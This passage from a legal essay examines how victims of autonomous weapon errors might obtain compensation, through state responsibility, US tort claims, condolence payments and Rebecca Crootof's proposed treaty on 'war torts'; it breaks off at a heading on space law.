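# Civil liability and no-fault compensation for victims of autonomous weapons

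## Who answers for the harm, and what states already owe

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. International humanitarian law, the law that governs how armed forces may fight, applies to it as to any other weapon and obliges its users to spare civilians. Since the Second World War, states have built courts to punish people who commit the worst breaches of that law, but they have done much less for victims. When an autonomous weapon kills someone by mistake, the family may have nobody to prosecute and nobody to claim compensation from. The proposed remedies are civil liability, which is a legal duty to pay the person harmed, as distinct from criminal punishment, and no-fault compensation, which is payment on proof of harm and its cause, with no finding that anyone did wrong.

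The nearest thing to a precedent is the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot it down while fighting Iranian small boats near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, then new, could track many aircraft at once. Aegis has a mode in which it identifies and attacks incoming threats by itself, for use when the operators are incapacitated, but it was not in that mode. *War Torts* (Crootof 2016) describes it as running semi-autonomously, with the crew authorising fire.

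Crootof also writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner as an F-14 fighter. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) attributed that mistake to the crew. A sailor picked up a military identification signal, possibly from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and announced the contact as an F-14. Others then reported that it was descending when it was climbing. The sensor data were accurate, and identifying the type of aircraft was a human task. Design still played some part. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, points out that the console did not show whether the plane was climbing or descending, and that the captain had less than five minutes to decide.

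People identified the target and fired, so this attack was not fully autonomous. But nobody aboard meant to kill civilians, and the United States eventually paid without admitting fault. Most of the legal difficulty would remain if there had been no crew.

### Why criminal law can come up empty

A programmer who sets a weapon to attack civilians commits a war crime, and so does a commander who recklessly sends a system that cannot tell fighters from residents into a city. Responsibility is harder to assign when no one acts wilfully. Crootof gives the example of a marine system that patrols a set region for enemy warships and torpedoes a cruise ship, even though its makers and users have taken care. Crootof expects such accidents sooner or later, because software with millions of lines of code behaves in ways that testing cannot fully cover, and in war an enemy is also trying to make it fail.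 This leaves an accountability gap, in which civilians suffer harm and the law can hold no person or body answerable for it.

The first obstacle is the mental element of a war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted people who acted with intent or recklessness (accepting a known risk), but not those who were merely careless. The International Criminal Court may be stricter. Article 30 of its statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision says otherwise, and Masoud Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), reads it, together with the court's *Katanga* case, as excluding recklessness too. If that is right, the court could no longer easily convict the commander who recklessly sent the weapon into the city.

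Prosecutors can also invoke command responsibility, which makes a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime if the superior had effective control over the subordinate and knew or had reason to know of the crime. *Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that the doctrine does not cover a robot's actions, because a robot has no mental state and so cannot commit a crime that a commander could have prevented or punished.

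Even if a court waived that objection, knowledge would be hard to show. The Yugoslavia tribunal required a commander to have information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, and it is unclear whether one robot's unlawful attack would put a commander on notice about that robot only or about every machine running the same software. Control would also be hard to show, because a commander may be unable to call off a system that reacts faster than a person can, and punishing the system afterwards makes no sense.

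The obvious fix is to lower the standard for criminal liability to negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The military lawyer Geoffrey Corn proposes a version that would apply to the officials who procured the weapon. Crootof opposes all such proposals because lethal accidents are common in war, so a crime of negligence would make nearly every commander a criminal. Prosecutors would then either leave the law unused or appear to use it for politics. Crootof also doesn't see how the law could be limited to autonomous weapons when a careless artillery strike kills just as many people.

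Human Rights Watch and Crootof agree that an autonomous weapon can cause harm for which nobody is criminally responsible. Human Rights Watch therefore wants a treaty banning the weapons. Crootof argues that a weapon's lawfulness has never depended on whether somebody can go to prison for what it does, and wants the state to pay for the harm instead.

### The case that there is no gap

Several governments would reject the premise. In their view, an autonomous weapon is a tool, and whoever decides to use it answers for that decision. The US Department of Defense reissued its directive on autonomy in weapon systems in January 2023 and kept the rule that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires those who authorise or operate such weapons to follow the law of war. In 2019, states discussing the subject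 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members proceed by consensus, endorsed the principle that accountability cannot pass to machines.

Berenice Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Dutch government's legal advisers, collects arguments that could strengthen this position. A commander who knowingly activates an unpredictable weapon may be reckless for that reason alone. One who makes no effort to learn how the weapon performs may be liable for that failure. Marta Bo, whom Boutin cites, would extend liability to operators who foresee and accept the risk of hitting civilians. Boutin does not claim that these arguments cover everyone. Operators may have too little real control over a fast, data-driven system to form the necessary intent, and prosecuting programmers for anything short of deliberate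 wrongdoing would probably be scapegoating.

If deploying a weapon known to be unpredictable is reckless, the responsibility gap nearly closes, because every user knows the weapon is unpredictable. Crootof thinks this reasoning goes too far, since human soldiers are also unpredictable and their commanders would be permanently on notice of future crimes. Her objection seems the stronger argument when a weapon has a long record of working properly, but it is weak when a new weapon is used in a crowded town. The gap is therefore real but narrower than the campaign literature implies. It widens as the weapons become more reliable, because a rare failure is harder to blame on anyone.

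Some defenders of autonomous weapons concede that the accountability gap exists but accept it. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, in work that Crootof cites, argue that preserving individual accountability does not justify giving up weapons that might spare lives.

### What a state owes, step by step

A prison sentence would not compensate the victims. An older body of law, state responsibility, requires a state that breaches international law to make good the injury. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, set out the rules in articles it finished in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat them as a statement of customary international law. Article 2 defines a wrongful act as conduct that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. Article 31 requires full reparation for the injury caused by such an act.

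Articles 34 to 37 set out three forms of reparation. Restitution restores the situation that existed before the breach. Compensation pays for damage that restitution cannot repair. Satisfaction addresses what neither can repair, and may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. Only money and acknowledgement are of any use to the relatives of the dead. Punitive damages are not available because, as Haim Abraham explains in *Frameworks for Accountability* (2023), the aim is only to undo the loss.

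**Attribution.** Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, makes a warring party responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". An autonomous weapon is not a person, but Crootof regards this as no obstacle, because the state that fields the weapon is responsible for it whether one compares it to a rifle or to a soldier. Boutin is more hesitant, because states act only through human beings, and if the operator had no real control over the attack, someone could dispute whether it was the state's conduct. The difficulty looks manageable, since an officer switched the system on under orders, and that decision is plainly an act of the state.

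A claim over a machine's error may fail on the question of **breach**. The Commission's articles contain no general requirement of fault, so whether fault matters depends on the rule that the claimant invokes. In the cruise ship example, that rule is humanitarian law's ban on attacking civilians. If the rule bans the outcome, the state breached it when the torpedo hit, whatever anyone believed, and must pay. Crootof's argument depends on something close to this reading, since it treats the sinking as a serious violation even though nobody acted wilfully. But one can also read the rule as a ban on aiming at people whom the attacker knows, or ought to know, to be civilians, in which case an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach.

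The law on proportionality gives the attacker some support. It compares the civilian harm expected from an attack with the military advantage anticipated, and nobody expected the harm from an unforeseen malfunction. Lawyers have not settled the question, and a state facing a large claim would contest it.

The Vincennes case shows how such a defence would work. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and concluded that, given what the captain believed, there was "no other prudent or responsible course". He placed the principal blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into an area of combat. On that account, the United States committed no breach and therefore owed no compensation.

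A claimant can try to show that the state breached a duty before the weapon was used. States party to Additional Protocol I must review new weapons for lawfulness before adopting them, and Boutin finds further duties at the design and purchasing stages. Saxon makes a similar argument from due diligence, the precautions a well-run government would take. There are precedents. In 1872 arbitrators held Britain responsible for failing to stop the building of a Confederate warship, and in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships of a minefield. Saxon admits that due diligence is a weaker basis than a direct violation, because it gives states more room to argue. It also faces the same problem as the criminal case, since the evidence of carelessness is in the defendant's own test records, and a claimant has no carelessness to prove if everyone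 was careful.

### Harm without a debt

A state may owe nothing for a death even when it is perfectly documented. Collateral damage, civilian harm incidental to an attack on a military target, is lawful if it is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Because no rule has been broken, Article 31 does not apply. If an autonomous drone correctly identifies and destroys an ammunition store, killing a family next door whose deaths the planners had counted and accepted, the state owes the surviving relatives nothing. If the drone had mistaken the family's house for the store, the relatives could at least argue that the attack was unlawful.

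Michael Reisman objected to this result in a 1997 article that Crootof quotes, writing that the term "collateral damage" may protect an attacker from criminal responsibility but should not remove a civil duty to compensate the victims promptly. Crootof proposes a new form of state liability, the war tort, in response to the same complaint. Abraham defends the existing rule, arguing that war permits some harms that peacetime law would treat as wrongs, and that a duty to pay for all of them would blur the difference between lawful and unlawful attacks.

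The claim of the family in the mistaken strike also normally belongs to its government, and individuals cannot bring a case before the International Court of Justice. The government may decline to sue, perhaps because the attacker is an ally, or may settle on terms the family never saw. Abraham would keep the right to reparation with states, which leaves nobody to make the claim for a victim whose own government fired the weapon.

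### Two cases that ended in money

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice on 17 May 1989, relying on two aviation treaties, according to the court's 1996 order in the *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. It had also offered $250,000 for each full-time worker killed and $100,000 for each of the others, provided that Tehran named a suitable intermediary to distribute the money, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Offers Up to $250,000 for Each Death on Iran Jet*. A lawsuit that families brought in the United States failed.

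The two governments settled in February 1996. Under the *Settlement Agreement* published by the International Court of Justice, the United States paid $61.8 million for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 each. Some accounts give a lower average of $213,000 because they divide the sum by all 290 dead, including 42 whom the agreement does not cover. The agreement records American "deep regret", admits no fault and bars either side from treating it as a precedent. David Briscoe's Associated Press report, *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*, put the rate at $300,000 for a wage-earner and $150,000 for anyone else. The total settlement was $131.8 million, and some accounts, including Saxon's, give roughly that figure as the price of the airliner. According to the United States, the remaining $70 million settled unrelated banking claims. Iran's news agency said that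 $30 million was for the aircraft, which US officials denied.

The published rates add up to the exact total if 164 of the 248 were wage-earners. With the same split, the 1989 offer would have totaled $49.4 million. American consumer prices rose by about a quarter between the two dates, which explains almost all of the difference. Nearly seven years of litigation between states therefore added very little to the real value of the payment, and no judge ruled on whether the shooting was unlawful.

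In Congo v. Uganda, the International Court of Justice ruled in 2005 that Ugandan forces had violated humanitarian and human rights law in the Congo, and that Uganda had failed in its duties as an occupying power. The two states could not agree on compensation, so in 2022 the court set it at $325 million. Congo had claimed more than $11 billion. The award included $225 million for harm to people. The court estimated that Uganda owed reparation for 10,000 to 15,000 deaths. Even if all $225 million had gone to the bereaved, with nothing for people who were wounded, raped or displaced, it would have come to at most $22,500 per death, less than a tenth of the average in the Iranian settlement.

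The court reached its figures by awarding global sums. Where mass violence had destroyed evidence, Congo did not have to prove each injury, and the judges chose an amount from the range the available evidence allowed. As Abraham recounts, Judges Tomka, Salam, Robinson and Yusuf had reservations about the consistency of this approach. Abraham shares some of these reservations and would allow global sums only for losses that have no market value.

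The judgment is an uncertain guide for victims of autonomous weapons because it concerned violations by soldiers, and the court did not have to decide whether an unintended machine error is a breach. The court's treatment of proof may matter more. In occupied territory, most of the burden of proof falls on the occupier. Elsewhere, the claimant must ordinarily prove its case, but the court held that the burden can shift to whichever party is better placed to establish a fact. A military that holds the only copy of a weapon's targeting logs is an obvious candidate to bear that burden.

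## Suing a government or manufacturer, or asking for payment

A family whose own government will not press its claim can sue, or ask the foreign military for money. American law is a sensible test because the United States is a leading developer of autonomous technology and its courts have a reputation for favouring injured people. Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that a victim who could not win there would be unlikely to do better elsewhere. Suppose an American autonomous drone mistakes a farmer's truck for a missile launcher and kills him in his own country, and his family finds an American lawyer and can pay for expert witnesses.

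### The claim against the government

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a state without its consent. Congress gave limited consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows claims for the negligence of federal employees. Human Rights Watch identifies three exceptions to the Act that the farmer's family would face.

One exception covers discretionary functions, which are decisions in which officials weigh policy. Choosing to buy an autonomous weapon, or to use it in a particular district, would probably count. Another exception covers claims that arise in a foreign country. It barred a claim by the estate of an engineer who died in a take-off crash at an American air base in Canada. It applies even when officials planned the operation from the United States, so the family could not avoid it by tracing the error to a software update written in Virginia. The last exception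 covers the combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war.

The combat exception barred a suit by some of the families of the victims of Iran Air Flight 655. They had sued the United States for negligence in operating the Vincennes, and the makers of its Aegis system for defective design. In *Koohi v. United States*, Reinhardt (1992), writing for a federal appeals court, rejected the government's argument that judges could not review a military decision at all. He reasoned that courts had reviewed wartime decisions before, even for enemy civilians, and that an award of damages interferes less with the conduct of a war than an order to stop doing something. A concurring judge, Andrew Kleinfeld, would have refused to hear the case. Another appeals court took a view closer to Kleinfeld's in 2017, in *bin Ali Jaber v. United States*, when it dismissed a suit over a drone strike in Yemen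 as a political question.

The Iran Air families overcame that objection but lost on immunity. Although Congress had not declared war on Iran, Reinhardt held that a "time of war" exists whenever the executive deliberately engages in significant hostilities with another nation's forces. The families had also sued under the Public Vessels Act, which covers harm done by government ships. That act contains no combat exception, but the court read one into it. The crew's mistake made no difference. Reinhardt wrote that the exception applied "whether the missiles we employ turn out to be 'smart' or dumb", and would have applied even if the crew had shot down the airliner on purpose.

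Reinhardt gave three reasons for the exception. The threat of liability makes people careful, and Congress did not want sailors to be cautious when survival might depend on boldness. War also harms countless innocent people, so it would make little sense to compensate the few harmed by negligence and not the many harmed by deliberate violence. And few Americans would want to punish their own servicemen for acts done to save their lives.

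Two of these reasons are much weaker for autonomous weapons. Engineers train and test a targeting system over months, with nobody shooting at them, and they should be cautious. If the drone had no crew, no serviceman was defending himself. The argument about singling out a few victims is as strong as ever, but it concerns fairness between victims, and a legislature could address it by paying more of them. Even if Congress repealed the combat exception, the farmer's family would lose because he died in a foreign country.

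### The claim against the manufacturer

A private company has no sovereign immunity, so the lawyer would turn next to whoever built the drone. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) supplies the main defence. A Marine helicopter copilot survived a crash off Virginia but drowned because, his father argued, the escape hatch opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded $725,000. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

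- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them; and
- the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court reasoned that a contractor facing liability for a design the government had chosen would either refuse to build it or charge more. Suing the contractor would then be a way to second-guess the government's choice.

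Human Rights Watch expected this defence to protect nearly every maker of autonomous weapons, because militaries would be closely involved in designing such complex machines. That may be too pessimistic, since *Boyle* does not protect a manufacturer who sells a stock model or whose specifications left the disputed feature open. The court gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the method of construction. A contract for targeting software may be similar, because the military can specify how often the system must identify a launcher correctly but may have no say in how a trained model distinguishes a launcher from a truck. A manufacturer who shared every design choice with the military would be safer, as would one who did not know of the danger, since the duty to warn covers only known dangers.

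In 2015, manufacturers had a second defense, the combat exception. In the Iran Air case, Reinhardt held that it also barred the claims against the makers of Aegis, because nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people at whom a military directs force. Other courts went further and protected service contractors who worked under military command in a war zone, even if they had disobeyed instructions.

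The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that broader rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on 22 April 2026. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries when a Taliban operative set off a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked on the base under Fluor, a contractor, and the Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise him. The majority held that federal law does not block a state-law claim over conduct that the government "neither ordered nor authorized". If combat immunity protects contractors at all, it covers only conduct that can fairly be treated as the military's own. The decision also displaced the tests used in other federal appeals courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*.

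Human Rights Watch's statement that manufacturers are immune from claims over wartime acts can therefore no longer be relied on as a general rule. How much this helps the farmer's family depends on whose decision the mistaken attack was. The manufacturer would say that an officer launched the drone, so the attack was the military's act, just as firing on the airliner was. The family would answer that the officer authorised attacks on missile launchers, and that hitting a truck departed from the military's instructions, much as Fluor's lax supervision did. No court has decided the point. The family's argument is reasonable, but *Hencely* concerned an American soldier and a contractor who broke express duties, and a judge could easily limit the ruling to such facts.

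Justice Samuel Alito's dissent describes a trial in which Fluor planned to blame the military, which was immune and would not be in court to defend itself. Commanders might have to testify about their decisions, and the government might have to invoke state secrets to withhold documents. Under South Carolina law, Fluor could owe the entire compensatory award even if the Army shared the blame. A drone manufacturer would likewise have good reason to argue that the software worked and the officer used it in the wrong place, which would put targeting decisions before a jury. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that defence companies would reconsider their prices, as the court had feared in *Boyle*. Congress could still restore the wider immunity by statute.

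*Hencely* opened one route for lawsuits, but another, under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, closed. The statute gives federal courts jurisdiction over claims by foreigners for wrongs that violate international law. Three Iraqis used it to sue CACI, a contractor, over torture at Abu Ghraib prison. They and other detainees had sued in 2008, and *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* recounts how 20 claims shrank to two over 16 years and five appeals. In 2024 a jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, and the appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026.

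Three months later, in *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, the Supreme Court ruled that judges may not create new rights to sue under the statute for violations of international norms. According to *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), the ruling left only the claims familiar in the eighteenth century: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and breaches of safe conduct. The three men argued that CACI had behaved like pirates, but the Fourth Circuit threw out the verdict on 28 August in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Inc* (2026). Salah Al-Ejaili, one of the three, told the Center for Constitutional Rights (2026) that what mattered most was that the jurors "believed us and sided with us".

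The farmer's family is left with an ordinary injury claim, under the law of an American state or perhaps of the country where he died.

### Why a defect is hard to prove

Even if no immunity applies, the family must show that the drone was defective. American product liability law covers manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its design, and design defects, where the design is unreasonably dangerous.

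Plaintiffs who cannot find a manufacturing defect often ask the court to infer one. If a car's brakes fail, for example, they were probably defective, because sound brakes do not fail. Human Rights Watch argues that this inference does not work for weapons, because collateral damage can be lawful and a weapon may kill civilians while working as designed. A civilian's death could result from a software fault, a situation the programmers failed to foresee, or a lawful strike. Courts have also been reluctant to find manufacturing defects in software because it is intangible.

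This reasoning is strongest where a real military target was nearby. The farmer was alone on the road, and no sensible account of the mission includes a deliberate attack on him. A court could infer that some part of the system failed, although the family would still have to rule out bad intelligence or a careless operator. The targeting logs might show what caused the attack, but the government could refuse to release them as state secrets.

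To prove defective design, the family would usually have to show that the drone's risks outweighed its benefits and that a reasonable alternative was available. The manufacturer would argue that the drone kept soldiers out of danger, which product law can count as a benefit even though humanitarian law is concerned with civilians. Human Rights Watch also expected comparable weapons to be scarce, which would leave the family with no safer model to cite. This problem should ease as more such weapons enter service, but the family would still need expensive experts. Judges might also prefer to blame the military, a sophisticated customer that ordered the weapon to its own requirements.

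### Asking the military

The family could instead file a claim with the armed forces. Under the Foreign Claims Act of 1942, military claims commissions can pay foreigners up to $100,000 for death, injury or damage caused by American forces abroad, and senior officials can approve more. Claimants have two years to apply and cannot appeal to a court. The Act can cover a road accident involving a military lorry, but it excludes harm that results "directly or indirectly" from combat by American forces.

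The exclusion has an exception for some accidents and malfunctions of military aircraft and their airborne weapons. The commissions may pay if the accident or malfunction is only indirectly related to combat and happens during preparation for a combat mission or on the way to or from one. The exception might cover a drone that crashed into a village on its way home. It probably wouldn't cover the farmer's family's claim, because the drone attacked him during the mission itself.

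In 2007 the American Civil Liberties Union published 496 claim files that it had obtained from the Army, nearly all of them from Iraq. Only 164, about a third, had led to a payment, and about half of those payments were condolence money, made outside the Act. Officers cited the combat exclusion in many of the refusals, though the files were not a random sample.

A condolence payment is *ex gratia*, meaning that a government makes it voluntarily and without admitting a legal duty. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2007 that payments in Iraq were usually capped at $2,500 for a death and $1,500 for a serious injury. The cap for a death was about a hundredth of the average payment per death in the Iran Air settlement. The Defense Department had spent more than $29 million on condolence payments in Iraq and Afghanistan over four years.

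Commanders like these payments because they are quick, need no finding of fault and can calm the community their troops must live among. The same features make them arbitrary. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military offered about $6,000 for each death. In 2016 the United States paid about €1.2 million, roughly 200 times as much, to the family of Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker killed in an American drone strike. A force that fights entirely from the air also lacks the local incentive to pay. The New York Times examined Pentagon assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, mostly from the air war against Islamic State, and found in 2021 that fewer than a dozen condolence payments had followed.

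Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for *ex gratia* payments from 2020, and the Defense Department reported making none that year. In a 2022 reform plan, the department promised better investigations and a more consistent response to victims, and it set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support the work. In March 2025 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon's new leadership was moving to close both the centre and the office responsible for the plan, although a statute requires the centre to exist. Payment remains at the military's discretion, and cutting the staff who investigate deaths makes it even less likely, since an officer will seldom pay for a death that the military has not confirmed.

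### After the strike on Minab

A strike on a school in Minab shows what families considering these routes can face. It killed about 120 children during the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (Newsweek, November 2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, overreliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The military used AI to help find targets, but people approved the attacks, so this was not an autonomous weapon strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

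The United States is not known to have paid the families. According to a Serbian news report, *Iran pokrenuo pravne postupke u SAD i četiri evropske zemlje zbog napada* (2026), Iran's vice-president for legal affairs, Majid Ansari, said on 22 November that the government had sent evidence to courts in five countries. He said some cases had begun and others were awaiting registration. *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, gave the same account. No independent source has confirmed the filings. Press TV's *‘They never came home’* (2026) reported on 30 November that bereaved families had also given evidence at a first civil hearing in Tehran.

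*The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines whether the attack broke humanitarian law. The answer would probably not affect a suit against the US government in an American court, because the combat exception bars claims over both lawful and unlawful attacks, and the children died in a foreign country. A Tehran court may well rule for the families, but American courts are very unlikely to enforce its judgment. In Europe, the families would face a different form of immunity.

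### Foreign courts and the case for immunity

Italian courts had ordered Germany to compensate victims of Nazi massacres and forced labour. Germany accepted that the acts were unlawful, but in *Germany v. Italy* (2012) the International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to three, that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by hearing the claims. A state is immune in foreign courts for what its armed forces do in an armed conflict, however grave the violation and even if the victims have no other remedy. Germany was still responsible for the acts, but Italian judges could not enforce that responsibility. Italy's Constitutional Court refused in 2014 to apply the ruling within Italy, but most courts would follow it, and a European judge with a Minab claim against the United States would probably dismiss it.

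The court reasoned that states are equal, so none may judge another's official acts. Governments also worry that hostile courts would turn every war into a contest of civil judgments. This reasoning does not apply when a defendant is sued in its own courts. There, defenders of immunity argue that liability would make soldiers too cautious in battle, and they appeal to the separation of powers. Kleinfeld and Alito both stress that the American constitution gives the conduct of war to the elected branches and that judges know little about how to fight a war.

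Britain offers a partial test of those fears. In 2013 its Supreme Court allowed the families of soldiers killed in Iraq to pursue negligence claims against the Ministry of Defence. Some claimants argued that a tank crew made a fatal mistake about a target because the ministry had failed to supply identification equipment. As Human Rights Watch notes, the ministry kept its immunity for high-level policy and for "decisions made in the heat of battle". Testing, equipping and training fall between those two, and many errors in an autonomous weapon would begin there. Foreign civilians have a harder time suing, because a separate doctrine can bar their claims over acts that the government authorised in military operations abroad. In 2021 Parliament also set a strict six-year limit on injury claims from overseas operations.

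Haim Abraham, in *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024), argues that states should pay for losses they wrongfully inflict on civilians in war. Abraham takes the test of wrongfulness largely from humanitarian law, so a loss that soldiers cause by breaking that law is a private wrong that the state must repair, while a loss they cause within the law is justified. This mostly answers the worry about caution, since soldiers would need to take no more care than the law already requires. It answers Alito less well, because a judge would still have to examine secret evidence and decide whether an attack was lawful. Military courts do this when they try soldiers for war crimes, though far less often than civil courts would have to if every bereaved family could sue.

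Abraham's proposal would help a family whose relative died in a reckless or indiscriminate attack. The farmer's family might still get nothing, because the state could argue that an honest mistake is not a breach.

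## Making states liable: the war torts proposal

A treaty could give the farmer's family a claim that succeeds even if everyone involved was careful, which no existing court offers. Rebecca Crootof has developed the idea in three articles. She calls the harms that a state should pay for "war torts", a tort being a civil wrong for which the injured person can seek money. The treaty's drafters must decide who pays, for which harm and on what standard, what defences to allow, and who may bring a claim and where. Crootof's answers changed a good deal between 2016 and 2023.

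### Who pays, and for what

In 2016 Crootof defined a war tort as a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which a state is responsible. She would make the state pay rather than the officer or the programmer, partly because the state has the money. The state also decides which weapons to buy and how widely to use them, so making it pay is more likely to discourage overuse. Criminal law would still apply, and one attack could be both a war crime and a war tort.

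Crootof suspects that governments mind being blamed more than they mind paying. The White House offered compensation eight days after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, but the United States never accepted Iran's allegation that it had committed a "massacre". Her other example is the clause of the Treaty of Versailles that made Germany responsible for the losses of the First World War. Germans called it the War Guilt Clause and felt humiliated, although a 1926 article that she cites compared it to a motorist's promise to pay for an accident. A separate word for harm that a state must pay for might let governments agree to pay without accepting guilt.

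The 2016 definition is narrow because a claimant still has to show a violation. If an honest mistake is not a violation, the farmer's family gets nothing. Crootof also proposed strict liability, under which a state must pay even if it took all reasonable care, but only for autonomous weapons. That rule might not have covered her own leading example, the Vincennes, because the crew authorised the shot themselves. A government could try to avoid the rule by having a soldier press a button to approve each attack. Crootof had argued that a crime of negligence could not sensibly be limited to one kind of weapon, and much the same objection applies to her strict rule.

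In the 2022 article, Crootof removed these limits and proposed that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict, so the family living next to the ammunition store could claim too. Cox (2023), in *Remarks by Brian L. Cox*, quotes the lawyer Emanuela-Chiara Gillard's earlier argument for this, that the victims of lawful and unlawful attacks are "equally in need".

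The wider rule would cost far more. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Hathaway and Squires, 2026) reports that more than 400,000 civilians died as a direct result of the wars that the United States and its allies have fought since 2001. Compensating for those deaths at the average rate of the Iran Air settlement would cost about $100 billion, although other parties to the wars would owe part of it.

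### Strict liability or negligence

Under a negligence rule, a claimant must show that the state failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Crootof argues that autonomous weapons make both nearly impossible to prove. Someone who swings a sword means to cut the person it hits, and a bombardier who drops every bomb on a town is at least reckless. But an autonomous weapon selects a target after the last human decision and before the death, and nobody could have fully predicted its choice. Courts faced a similar difficulty with complex consumer products, and many responded by holding manufacturers liable without proof of fault.

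Crootof also argues that using these weapons is ultra-hazardous, meaning that no amount of care can remove the risk of serious harm. Domestic law often applies strict liability to such activities and to keeping dangerous animals. Only the state that fields the weapon can reduce the risk, for instance by keeping the weapon away from towns or protecting its software from hackers, so Crootof would make that state pay for the harm that still occurs.

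An invented example shows the difference the standard makes. Suppose a state plans 100 missions, each with a 1% chance of an error that does $5 million of harm to civilians. The expected harm over the whole series is $5 million. A safeguard costing $1 million for the series would halve the chance of error, preventing $2.5 million of expected harm. A reasonable state would buy it, and a court applying a negligence rule would hold the state liable only if it had failed to do so.

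| Rule and choice | Expected cost to the state | Expected loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no safeguard | $5 million | none |
| Negligence, safeguard bought | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| Strict liability, no safeguard | $5 million | none |
| Strict liability, safeguard bought | $3.5 million | none |

The state buys the safeguard under either rule, because that is cheaper than going without. Each mission still carries a 0.5% chance of error, or $25,000 of expected harm. Under negligence the careful state pays none of this, so it has reason to fly a mission worth only $10,000 to it, but under strict liability it would cancel any mission worth less than $25,000. Crootof relies on a point from the economic analysis of accident law, that strict liability makes a state consider how often to use a weapon as well as how carefully.

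The table assumes that victims can prove carelessness whenever it occurred. If they could prove it in only one case in ten, a state that skipped the safeguard would expect to pay $500,000 under negligence, half the cost of the safeguard, and would have no financial reason to buy it. Strict liability gives the state a financial reason to buy the safeguard only if enough victims can reach a court and collect. The safeguard saves the state $2.5 million if every victim collects, but if less than 40% of the harm leads to payment, it costs more than it saves.

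By 2022 Crootof was less definite about the standard of liability. Abraham reports that she described strict liability as better for claimants and a duty of reasonable care as better for defendants, and left the choice open. The choice matters for lawful harm because a military that plans a strike carefully, foresees a family's death and lawfully accepts it has not been negligent. A negligence rule would therefore undo much of what the 2022 article added.

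### Defences, claimants and courts

Crootof's 2016 proposal would allow the state to plead contributory negligence, meaning that the victim was partly to blame. The state would have to prove that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk. A person who ignored warnings and walked onto a firing range might lose some or all of the award, but a farmer driving along an ordinary road would not.

Crootof proposed a new official, the International Representative Plaintiff, to bring claims for victims whose governments will not act and who cannot afford to sue. Much like prosecutors, these officials would decide independently which cases to bring, and both states and individuals could petition them. A family whose own government fired the weapon would then have someone to make its claim. But the officials could not take every case, and a family they turned down would be no better off unless the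 treaty also let individuals sue.

The cases would go to a tribunal that heard only claims about autonomous weapons. The International Court of Justice could in theory hear them, but when Crootof wrote, only 72 of the UN's 193 members accepted its compulsory jurisdiction, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. She thought such states might accept a specialised tribunal more readily because it would not expose them to other kinds of suit. The treaty could also require its members to allow claims in their own courts, which might mean waiving sovereign immunity. A single country could instead pass a law that let victims from anywhere sue, but Crootof much preferred an international regime because lawsuits against foreign states cause diplomatic trouble.

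In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) revisits all these choices. She compares international tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds, hybrid systems and domestic courts, and works through the possible claimants, defendants, defences and remedies. Her main aim is to make victims more likely to receive compensation. She objects to creating a new body for each crisis, such as the claims commission then proposed for Ukraine, because such bodies help only politically popular groups of victims. Her range of options is more useful to a negotiator than the 2016 plan, because a government that would never accept a new tribunal might accept a claims commission.

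### A precedent in space law

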